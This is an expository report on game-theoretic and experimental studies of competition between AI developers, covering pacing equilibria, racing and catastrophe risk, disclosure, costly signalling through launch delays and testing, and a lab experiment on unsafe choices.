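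In the model, a firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Both firms therefore earn more if both advance equally. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

If the hazard above the threshold is a constant h, two firms that start level on the threshold can each expect, as a multiple of current profits:

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace forever,
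- 1/(r − (α − β) + h) if both race forever.

Pacing is worth more than racing when h is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), that is, when the danger the firms avoid outweighs the growth they give up. For example, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing is worth 1/(2 + h), so pacing is worth more once h exceeds 0.5.

| Hazard h | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
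|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (low) | 0.40 | 0.44 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.75 (middle) | 0.40 | 0.36 | Both racing and pacing |
| 1.5 (high) | 0.40 | 0.29 | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

At low hazard an agreement to pace would fail, because either firm could race and secure at least 0.44 whatever the other did.

In the middle region, both firms can keep pacing. Suppose each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever once either firm races. A firm that starts racing gains no lead, because its rival sees the change at once and races too. It ends up with 0.36 instead of 0.40, so it has no reason to start. Joint pacing is therefore an equilibrium whenever its payoff is at least as high as that of joint racing.

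The firms may still race, because in the middle region racing is an equilibrium too. If a firm's rival races regardless, the rival's model determines the risk. A firm that starts level and slows down alone faces the same risk and earns less. A firm with a lead can reduce the risk by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead would get a payoff of 0.3448 by racing on and 0.3396 by slowing until its rival drew level. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each will do it only if it expects the other to. A public agreement could help in this region by changing what they expect, but not at low hazard, where each firm would gain by breaking it.

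The high region begins at (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 in this example. In this region, the danger is great enough that a leader gains by staying on the threshold for a while, even against a rival that always races.

The starting point also matters, because existing models remain dangerous during a pause and the firms give up growth while they wait. At a hazard of 0.75, two equally advanced firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if the threshold can catch up with them within about 0.08 units of time. At a hazard of 1.5, they will wait up to about 0.23 units. If the threshold is further behind, they race, even under the strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The units do not correspond to calendar time because Fudenberg and Koh do not fit the model to data. But the results imply that two companies would find it easier to agree on a slower pace before they were far ahead of safety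 research than afterwards.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, since racing then offers less extra growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. But the firms in the model can't speed up safety progress themselves, because the threshold rises at the same speed whatever they do.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that both firms know the hazard and can see where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about both. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.25 will race even if its rival believes it is 0.75 and offers to pace. On the other hand, the paper assumes that firms ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, and notes that firms would find it easier to hold back if they cared about this harm.

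### A race with calendar dates

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies and gives estimates in months and percentages. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company splits its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each company choose its share for capability research.

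Two forces make these companies move faster than they would if they set their pace together. The first is a contest for commercial leadership, which a company is more likely to win if it finishes early. In Gan's main case, a company that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

Gan calls the other force the hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy what all three companies stand to gain, but each company considers only its own loss, which is a third of the loss that its extra speed may cause the industry.

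Hazard adds up over the takeoff period to a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Companies acting together would accept another month's delay if it lowered H by at least 0.0025, which is what it costs them to wait a month for their profits. A racing company would accept the month only if it lowered H by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's figures this comes to about 0.083, or 33 times as much. The cost of waiting contributes 0.0025, the hazard externality 0.005 and the contest 0.075.

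| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Every figure in the first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, and presents them as illustrative. He also assumed that racing companies would spend 50% of their computing power on research, and then set the strength of competition so that they would choose that share. The model therefore provides no evidence that competition makes companies go this fast. The 69-month figure is a result, but it depends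 on the same inputs. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the common rule would stretch it to 84 months.

The common rule leaves less than a thousandth of computing power for capability research. Takeoff still finishes in under six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The rule maximizes the companies' combined profits, but it doesn't account for what customers lose by waiting for better models or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the companies.

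Delay helps in this model because safety researchers keep learning during it. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and companies would not slow down at all, whether racing or following a common rule. The 69-month figure therefore depends on extra months producing useful safety knowledge, however strong competition is.

Gan attributes most of the difference between racing and coordination to the contest, but the share depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk, while removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. The calibration has no solution for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes 50% an equilibrium.

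### What one company's restraint achieves

If one of the three companies in Gan's model cuts its research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from binding all three companies to the rule. Milder restraint by one company achieves a similar proportion. If it cuts its research to 10%, its rivals choose 46% and the chance of catastrophe is 68%, compared with 52% if all three were held to 10%.

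Rivals might not slow down. Gan finds that, for small changes, they slow down if the prize is large relative to what each company keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if the prize is relatively small. His main case lies exactly on the boundary between slowing down and speeding up.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also model firms dividing limited resources between speed and safety, but they are more hopeful about commitments. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains their finding that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. They differ from Gan partly in degree, since rivals in his model also slow down when one company makes a large cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region,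 rivals may or may not slow down when the leader does, depending on which equilibrium the firms expect.

The models agree more closely on the effect of adding competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts the firms' efforts from safety to speed. In Gan's model, each added company brings its own computing power. Two racing companies spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% risk, while four spend the maximum of 95% and face an 81% risk. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms above a certain market size keep racing even though they expect that reaching their goal will leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

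Gan also applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but more capability research would offset some of the benefit. If all three companies in the model raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, they would also raise capability research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4%.

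This conclusion follows from how Gan represents the accord. An auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a company to delay a release, but Gan's equations do not include that possibility. He acknowledges that his model does not measure monitoring and oversight, so it cannot show whether they would work.

### Does it help to know what rivals can do?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams usually take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

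In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company keeps a new system internal for a fixed lag before deploying it. Rivals cannot see the system until it is deployed, and it creates no profits or risk before then. A firm can therefore race in secret during the lag and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. With the figures used earlier and a hazard of 0.75, pacing can hold only if the lag is at most about 0.27 units of time. The limit falls to 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and rises to 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Pacing can hold with any lag in the high region, but it cannot hold in the low region even without a lag.

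Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about time. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, capability is a matter of luck and each team chooses its safety level once. A leader that knows the second team's capability can work out how many precautions it can drop and still win, and nobody can respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's capability results from its earlier choices. A rival that sees this capability can tell whether the firm has kept to the agreed pace, and can respond if it has not.

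The other important assumption is how much a small lead is worth. Armstrong and colleagues have the highest score win every time. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, so that with two competitors the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two competitors' scores, each being capability minus safety as before. The number m measures how decisive a small lead is, and as it grows the rule approaches Armstrong and colleagues' version. Publishing capabilities has two effects here. Some competitors discover that they are far apart and relax, while others discover that they are close and cut precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. Ordinary model launches are probably not that decisive, because customers can switch later or use several models.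 A race in which the first company to reach some level of AI kept its lead permanently would be different.

Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every company immediately publishes all its capability findings. No company could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard its research added, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. He concedes that real publication falls short of this because companies publish late, keep some work private, and also inform foreign rivals.

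What companies disclose, and when, therefore matters. Rivals can learn how close the race is from benchmark scores published on launch day, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of knowledge leads teams to cut precautions. The scores give little reassurance about what a company is building internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could provide that reassurance, and they give METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, as an example. Such evaluators could confirm that a company had kept to a promised pace, but this would still reveal some information about how close the race was, because a rival that knows a company's starting point and pace can work out its capability.

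### Testing windows and boards

Development speed in these models is separate from the length of a testing window. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, speed is the rate at which capability grows, and in Gan's, the research share determines when takeoff ends. A company could slow its research for a year and still give outside testers only a week, or develop at full speed and then hold the finished model back for a month. The safety level in Armstrong and colleagues' model comes closest to safety testing, because a team that skipped a test would lower it, but it also covers every other precaution.

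Longer testing may make it slightly easier to race in secret, because it extends the lag that Fudenberg and Koh describe. If testers have a model for 20 business days before release, rivals wait about a month longer to see it. A company could avoid this by telling rivals or a trusted evaluator about the model when testing begins.

None of these models includes a board. Each developer is a single decision-maker with one goal, so SpaceX, where Musk controls the votes, would look the same as OpenAI, where a separate foundation's committee can halt a release. The nearest substitute for modelling a board is to change the developer's goal and see how the results change, although none of the papers applies its model to governance.

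A board that was more patient than its chief executive but otherwise no different would hardly slow the company down, because impatience accounts for only 0.0025 of the 0.083 that Gan's racing company demands for a month's delay. A board that also counted rival companies' losses would slow it more. Gan calculates that if all three companies take full account of the hazard they add while still competing for the prize, capability research falls from 50% to 3.1% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. But this requires the same change at all three companies, and one cautious board would face the limits on lone restraint described above.

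Oversight might also help by making a company's promises more believable. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down only if they find a company's commitment convincing. They may not believe a chief executive who can reverse that commitment at will. Overseers who could block a reversal would make it more credible, provided that rivals knew they had this power. However, a board that cared more than its chief executive about commercial leadership would push the company to race harder. In Gan's model, when the prize rises from half to three quarters of the industry's total value, all three companies increase capability research to the 95% maximum, and the risk rises to 81%.

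## What a launch or a delay tells others

Outsiders judge a company partly by when it ships. A company may therefore launch early to look strong, even if another month of testing would lose it few sales, or delay a launch to look careful. Economists use signalling theory to work out when outsiders should treat such a choice as evidence of strength or care, and when any company could have faked it.

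### Why outsiders believe costly signals

Michael Spence developed the theory in the 1970s to explain why employers value education, and he shared a Nobel prize for this work in 2001. The theory starts from the premise that workers know more about their own productivity than employers do, as Econlib's *Michael Spence* explains.

In his simplest example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Education teaches nothing useful, and each unit costs the productive worker 0.5 and the unproductive worker 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The productive worker studies because she ends up with 1.25 instead of 1. The unproductive worker doesn't, because he would end up with only 0.5. Employers can then rely on the diploma as a sign of productivity, because getting one would cost unproductive workers more than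 it would raise their pay.

Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, notes that signaling is simple when both sides want accurate information to get through. It is harder in markets where buyers cannot easily detect quality and sellers gain by exaggerating it. The sale of AI models fits this description fairly well. Other economists have applied the theory to companies, such as firms that pay dividends to convince investors that they are profitable (*A. Michael Spence*, Nobel Prize website).

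### Skipping tests to look strong

The same reasoning works for launch dates. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A strong company and a weak company each have a new model, and outsiders cannot tell whose is better. Either company gains 10 if outsiders think it is strong and 0 if they think it is weak. Either can launch early by skipping weeks of testing. Each skipped week subtracts 1 from the strong company's gain and 2.5 from the weak company's, because the weak company's model has more faults for users to discover in public.

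If the weak company skips four weeks of testing and outsiders take it for strong, it gains 10 and loses 10. If it had to skip more than that, it would do better to test properly and let people think it is weak. The strong company can therefore prove itself by skipping slightly more than four weeks, which leaves it with a net gain of almost 6. It skips the tests only to be believed, even though its customers may not need the model any sooner and its engineers may consider the tests useful.

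Outsiders could insist on an even earlier launch, and the strong company would go along with anything up to ten weeks. Just over four is the least that works. The result also depends on the conditions:

| Situation | Cost of a skipped week (strong, weak) | Weeks the strong company skips | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1, 2.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Being thought strong is worth 20 | 1, 2.5 | 8 | 12 |
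| Users find the weak model's faults faster | 1, 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Customers punish both companies for skipped tests | 3.5, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Outsiders can see reliable test results | 1, 2.5 | 0 | 10 |

(The strong company has to skip slightly more than the number of weeks shown, except in the last row.)

A rival's launch could have the effect shown in the second row. Customers who had assumed that a company was near the front of the field may start to doubt it. Proving its position would then become more valuable, so the company would skip more tests to do so. An upcoming funding round could have a similar effect.

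A rule that made every company complete its tests would stop strong companies from proving their quality by launching early, so outsiders would value every company at the average. Suppose outsiders value a strong company at 10 and a weak one at 0, and a strong company that rushes to prove itself keeps 6. If three companies in four are strong, the average is 7.5, and even strong companies would benefit from the rule. If only half are strong, the average is 5, and a strong company would rather be free to rush. Companies confident of their own quality may therefore oppose a minimum testing window even though they dislike skipping tests.

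The example assumes that rushing costs the strong company less, which may be wrong. An established developer with many business customers has a lot to lose from a faulty launch, while a newcomer may have little reputation to damage. If the costs were reversed, at 2.5 for the strong company and 1 for the weak one, the weak company would always be willing to rush further, and a hurried launch should make outsiders think less of a company. The example also leaves out the harm that an untested model does to the public, so a signal that works well for the company can still leave everyone else worse off.

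### When outsiders can see the testing

A company may launch early because its researchers finished early or because its testers had less time. The launch date alone doesn't show which, so outsiders can mistake skipped tests for fast research. They would need to know how long testing lasted to tell the difference.

Disclosing how long a company tested matters if customers then hold the skipped weeks against it. Disclosure does not by itself remove the reason to skip, because outsiders in the worked example already infer the skipped weeks from the release date. In the table's fourth row, customers' reactions make both companies lose a further 2.5 for each week skipped. The weak company now gives up after skipping two weeks, so the strong one has to skip only half as many as before. But the strong company now loses 3.5 for each week it skips, and it keeps 3 instead of 6.

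Publishing reliable test results helps the strong company much more than publishing the hours it spent testing. If outsiders could see from the results that its model was better, releasing early would add nothing, so the company could test in full and keep the whole 10. A system card might show this if readers trusted the results and the company had tested the version it released. The card would need enough detail for readers to distinguish good models from bad ones. Rivals would also learn from it how close the race is, which leads them to cut precautions in some models of AI races.

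### Delay as a sign of caution

A company that wants to look careful can test for longer or withhold a finished model. For this to convince anyone, waiting must hurt a careful company less than a careless one. That is plausible, because both lose sales while they wait, but only the careful company values what the extra tests find.

In 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to governments and AI companies in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the New York Times later reported that Altman had complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's.

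CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. The paper's four kinds come from political science, where Kai Quek set them out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021):

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that will be expensive to break, such as a promise to run certain tests.
- **Sunk costs** are costs the sender pays at the start and cannot recover, such as the cost of building a testing facility.
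- **Installment costs** fall due later, such as the cost of continuing inspections.
- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back through its later conduct. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

The paper's case study of companies contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers found it useful, but it did little to convince a wider audience that OpenAI put safety first, because ChatGPT had come out four months earlier. Although OpenAI had meant ChatGPT only as a research preview, competitors hurried to respond, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Competitors learned something about OpenAI's pace from the launch that the company had not meant to convey, and they gave it more weight than the system card.

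Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. Imbrie and colleagues saw this as a costly signal because the company gave up possible revenue to avoid encouraging the kind of rush that ChatGPT set off. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, though the term fits only loosely because Anthropic could have ended the losses at any time by launching Claude.

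Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) reports that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly, and began deployment once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The delay fits the condition for a believable signal, because a company that wants a model for safety research loses less by keeping it internal than one that doesn't.

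However, Anthropic published this account in March 2023, when it was already deploying Claude. A delay that outsiders don't know about cannot influence them while it lasts. Afterwards, they had to take the company's word for the reason, and a young company with few sales staff might have launched late anyway. The delay may still have slowed the race because rivals had no product to respond to, but that effect would have been the same whatever Anthropic's motives.

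A critic whose argument appears in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. If the critic is right, the delay led people to expect more restraint than the company publicly promised. A company can easily disregard such expectations, because nobody can point to a written promise that it broke.

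### Promises that are expensive to break

Public promises are easier to check. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines such promises in analyzing how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper's model is about states, but part of the reasoning also applies to companies.

They find that sunk costs are a poor way for a state to show it is peaceful. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from appearing restrained, because it can attack later if nobody stops it now, so it will pay any price a peaceful state would. The money is gone whatever the state does next, so having spent it gives the state no reason to keep its word. By the same logic, a company that planned to race once it had a lead might spend heavily on a safety institute if this kept regulators away until then.

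Tying hands works differently, since the state faces a penalty only if it breaks its promise. But the penalty must exceed what even an aggressive state would gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a state's reputation would be enough, especially if voters approved of the broken promise or the state had become too powerful for others to punish. They also note that intentions change with personnel. A company's intentions can likewise change when it gets new management or new shareholders.

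Companies are easier to hold to a promise than a dominant state would be, because they answer to courts and regulators and their customers can leave. They could also use an escrow, one of the paper's less familiar proposals. An AI company might deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit it if it released a model before completing agreed tests. A veto held by a board or outside body would bind the company even more tightly.

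A safety policy that a company can rewrite by itself binds the company only to the extent that rewriting it would do the company harm. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), under the revised policy Anthropic promises to delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, observes that the earlier commitment was in force when investors valued the company at $183 billion and gone by the time they valued it at $380 billion. The two valuations suggest that the company could withstand any damage to its reputation, but they don't show that investors approved of the change, because Anthropic's business was growing quickly.

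### Announcing a model before it ships

A company can claim a lead without releasing a model. In a preannouncement, it describes or demonstrates a product well before customers can use it. If the product arrives very late or never, people call it vapourware.

Economists have studied product preannouncements mainly in computing. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in the American Economic Review in 1986 that a preannouncement can persuade customers to wait for a new product instead of joining the users of an existing one. The announcement can hurt the rival that sells the existing product, even if that product is better.

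OpenAI previewed its o3 model on 20 December 2024 with high benchmark scores and invited safety researchers to apply for early access. It released o3 on 16 April 2025. The preview let OpenAI claim a lead almost four months before the release. Some outside testers said they still had only days to test the model, though the early claim should have relieved the pressure on testing. The preview scores were also an unreliable guide to the product. ARC Prize, which runs one of the benchmarks, said the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December. The released model scored well below the earlier one.

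A preview's effect on testing depends on what the company promises. A preview without a date leaves testers free to take as long as they need, but it is easy to give, and even a weak company can put on a good demonstration. A firm date is more convincing because missing it would embarrass the company, but the wish to avoid that embarrassment can also lead it to shorten testing. Suppose a company loses three times as much from each week of delay, through lost credibility, as from each week of testing it skips. If development overruns by two weeks, the company will cut two weeks of testing.

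A company could keep most of the benefit by announcing the model, promising a date when testing will end, and making the launch depend on the results. Independent test scores would also help, as long as the testers later repeated their tests on the released version.

### Quiet periods

Companies also choose when to publish nothing. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) describes AI developers as having long quiet spells, bursts of small updates, and occasional major changes. He models a single firm that knows the state of its technology and reputation better than the market does. The firm can improve its position with a "patch", which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a "pivot", such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to undo. In the model's equilibrium, the firm patches when its position falls to a lower threshold and pivots when it rises to an upper one.

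The firm also controls how often it publishes noisy results on performance and safety. Each result makes the market's estimate of the firm jump, and between results the estimate drifts predictably. If controlling publication is easy enough, the firm does best to pause it briefly when a decision is close, so that a stray result can't move the estimate at that moment. Buhai predicts that firms will publish few or no evaluation reports and release notes shortly before a major release, then many on the day.

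The firm in this model announces its quiet periods in advance, so the market learns nothing from its silence. Real companies seldom do this, so outsiders must guess whether a silent company is preparing a launch, repairing a dangerous fault or falling behind. Rivals who guess that a launch is coming may bring forward their own.

The prediction does not fit well with previews like o3's, which were heavily publicized months before the release. Part of the reason may be that Buhai's firm has no competitors, while a company that fears losing customers to a rival has a motive to talk early. If he is right about the final weeks, though, companies will publish least about safety when an outsider's objection could still change the release.

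### Giving defenders the model first

Some delays do good even if they convince nobody. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public because of the model's hacking skill. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could repair their software before attackers obtained a similar model.

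*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of release. Defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and build a working exploit, or derive one from the patch. The AI company moves first, choosing how many weeks to keep the new model from attackers. Its payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed amount for each week of delay.

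Giving attackers and defenders a better model at the same time hardly helps the defenders. When both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defenders' losses fall by only about 4%. Giving defenders the model first helps them more. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the company's best choice is a 24-week head start, which lowers attack frequency to 0.27. Withholding the model from everyone gives defenders no advantage, because both sides then keep using the older one.

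The case for giving some head start is stronger than the case for making it 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues estimated each model's skill using five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, and they assumed a cost of delay instead of measuring it. When they varied the skill estimates for this step and assumed one software flaw instead of two, a head start was still best in 95% of cases, but the typical length was 12 weeks. Some evidence also comes from practice, as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its early access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities.

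The paper leaves competition between AI companies to future work. Competition would probably shorten the head start, since in the paper's model a higher cost of delay leads the company to choose a shorter one. If a rival released an equally capable model to everyone, attackers would use that one, and the first company would lose its reason for waiting.

### When a show of caution fails

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a company can signal good intent without doing the work behind it, how the signal's meaning depends on who is looking, and how that meaning changes once companies have an incentive to send it. A delay can be an unreliable signal in all three respects.

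A delay proves little about a company's commitment to safety if the company gives up little by waiting. A company that is short of computing power, or whose model performs worse than a rival's, may have nothing to launch, in which case it loses nothing by calling the wait a safety measure. A long system card also proves little, because it costs little compared with the revenue from a frontier model.

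A company that delays a release at its own expense may be unable to prove why it waited. The best proof might be the details of a dangerous-capability test, but publishing them could help attackers. CSET acknowledges this tension between transparency and security. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, and outsiders had to judge those pauses largely from the companies' own explanations.

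Delay can also be good marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. This publicity can make delay a much weaker sign of caution. Suppose a company gains 10 from being thought careful, and each week of delay a careful company loses 1 and a careless one loses 2.5. A delay of just over four weeks is then convincing, because a careless company would lose more than it gained by waiting that long. Now suppose that withholding a model brings either company publicity worth 2 a week. The careless company's net loss falls to 0.5 a week, so a delay must exceed 20 weeks to be convincing. If the publicity is worth 2.5 or more a week, the careless company loses nothing by waiting, and no delay is long enough to tell the two apart.

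This doesn't mean that Anthropic withheld Mythos for publicity. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* gives a harsh account of the company's record but does not call its safety warnings marketing, since a timeline cannot show what people intended. Mozilla's repairs are better evidence than the announcement because they were useful whatever Anthropic's motive, and people outside the company can confirm them.

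### Which kinds of safety customers can reward

Optimists think the market solves much of this. Businesses that offer a model to their own customers suffer when it misbehaves. They can run trials before buying, write standards into contracts and switch supplier after a bad experience. A developer that expects to sell to them for years has a reason to test well even if nobody inspects its tests, because it will eventually lose sales if its models are faulty.

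Sceptics reply that customers see only the faults that appear in their own use. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000. A business that has a million conversations with it will see about ten failures, while one that has 10,000 will most likely see none. Neither will learn that the model could help somebody design a weapon, since honest customers don't ask it to. The victims of such misuse may never have bought anything from the developer.

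Both views can be right about different risks. Reputation gives developers a fairly strong reason to test for unreliability, rudeness and leaks of customer data, but a much weaker one to test for rare or catastrophic dangers. Testing for these dangers also takes skilled people the longest, so it is the most likely to be cut back when a company wants to launch early.

Outside evaluators could show customers these dangers, but only if the developer doesn't control what they publish. Independent overseers inside the company wouldn't need a signal, since they could read the test results and ask what staff had left out. To reassure anyone else, they would have to say publicly what they had seen, or have a record of stopping launches that outsiders could check.

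## Experiments with people and with AI models

Researchers can also study racing by paying people to compete and recording their choices, though few have done so with a race that resembles AI development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy".

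### The rules of the race

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player one step forward and Unsafe moves a player 1.5 steps. Each player also earns points in every round:

| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **You choose Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

From round five onward, each round has a 20% chance of being the last. Races therefore last nine rounds on average, although the instructions mistakenly said ten. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

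The winner of a race could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from that race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a fixed maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept the points from each round. A hundred points were worth £2, and everyone who finished also received a fixed £2.

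Suppose Ann and Ben play with a maximum risk of 60% and the race ends after five rounds.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's points | Ben's points | Ann's total steps | Ben's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

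Ann wins by half a step, and the prize raises her total from 8.4 points to 108.4. She chose Unsafe in three rounds out of five, so her chance of a setback is 3/5 of 60%, or 36%. Her expected earnings are therefore 64% of 108.4, or 69.4 points. Ben keeps 6.6 points for certain. If he had chosen Unsafe in the last round, he would have tied with Ann, and his expected earnings would have been 37.1 points after allowing for a setback.

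Every Unsafe choice adds the same extra half step, so whoever chooses Unsafe more often always wins. One Unsafe choice is enough to beat an opponent who makes none. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, that choice carries a 10% risk and gives expected earnings of 99.4 points, compared with 59 for a player who ties by always choosing Safe. The game is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the smallest lead wins everything, than to a market where the second-best AI company still has customers.

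### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected fewer Unsafe choices with a 90% maximum risk than with a 60% maximum. They also expected people's general attitude toward risk to affect their choices.

Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose Unsafe an average of 56.4% of the time when the maximum was 90%, and 55.8% when it was 60%. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had first asked everyone to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

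The researchers added the 10% group after the first results did not match their theory. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, just significantly more than in either of the other groups in a simple comparison. But 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is not significant in a regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the influence of paired players on each other. The very large change in personal risk therefore had at most a modest effect on behaviour.

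The paper's title refers to findings from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not predicted. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. The researchers tested whether a player's choice depended on the opponent's previous choice, the player's own previous choice, and the gap between them in steps.

The clearest pattern is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for the opponent's last choice is 0.607 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by e^0.607, or 1.83. A player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe has a 65% chance after the opponent chooses it.

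The size of this effect depends on the statistical model, and the effect of race position depends on it even more:

| Statistical model | Opponent's last choice was Unsafe | Each step the player is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered model, with a separate baseline for each pair | 0.28 (odds × 1.33), p = 0.057 | −0.29, p = 0.064 |
| Each factor has one effect in all situations | 0.83 (odds × 2.30), p < 0.001 | +0.07, not significant |
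| Effects vary with both players' last choices | 0.64 (odds × 1.90), p = 0.001 | −0.24, p = 0.113 |
| The same, also counting the player's first-round choice | 0.61 (odds × 1.83), p = 0.002 | −0.30, p = 0.048 |

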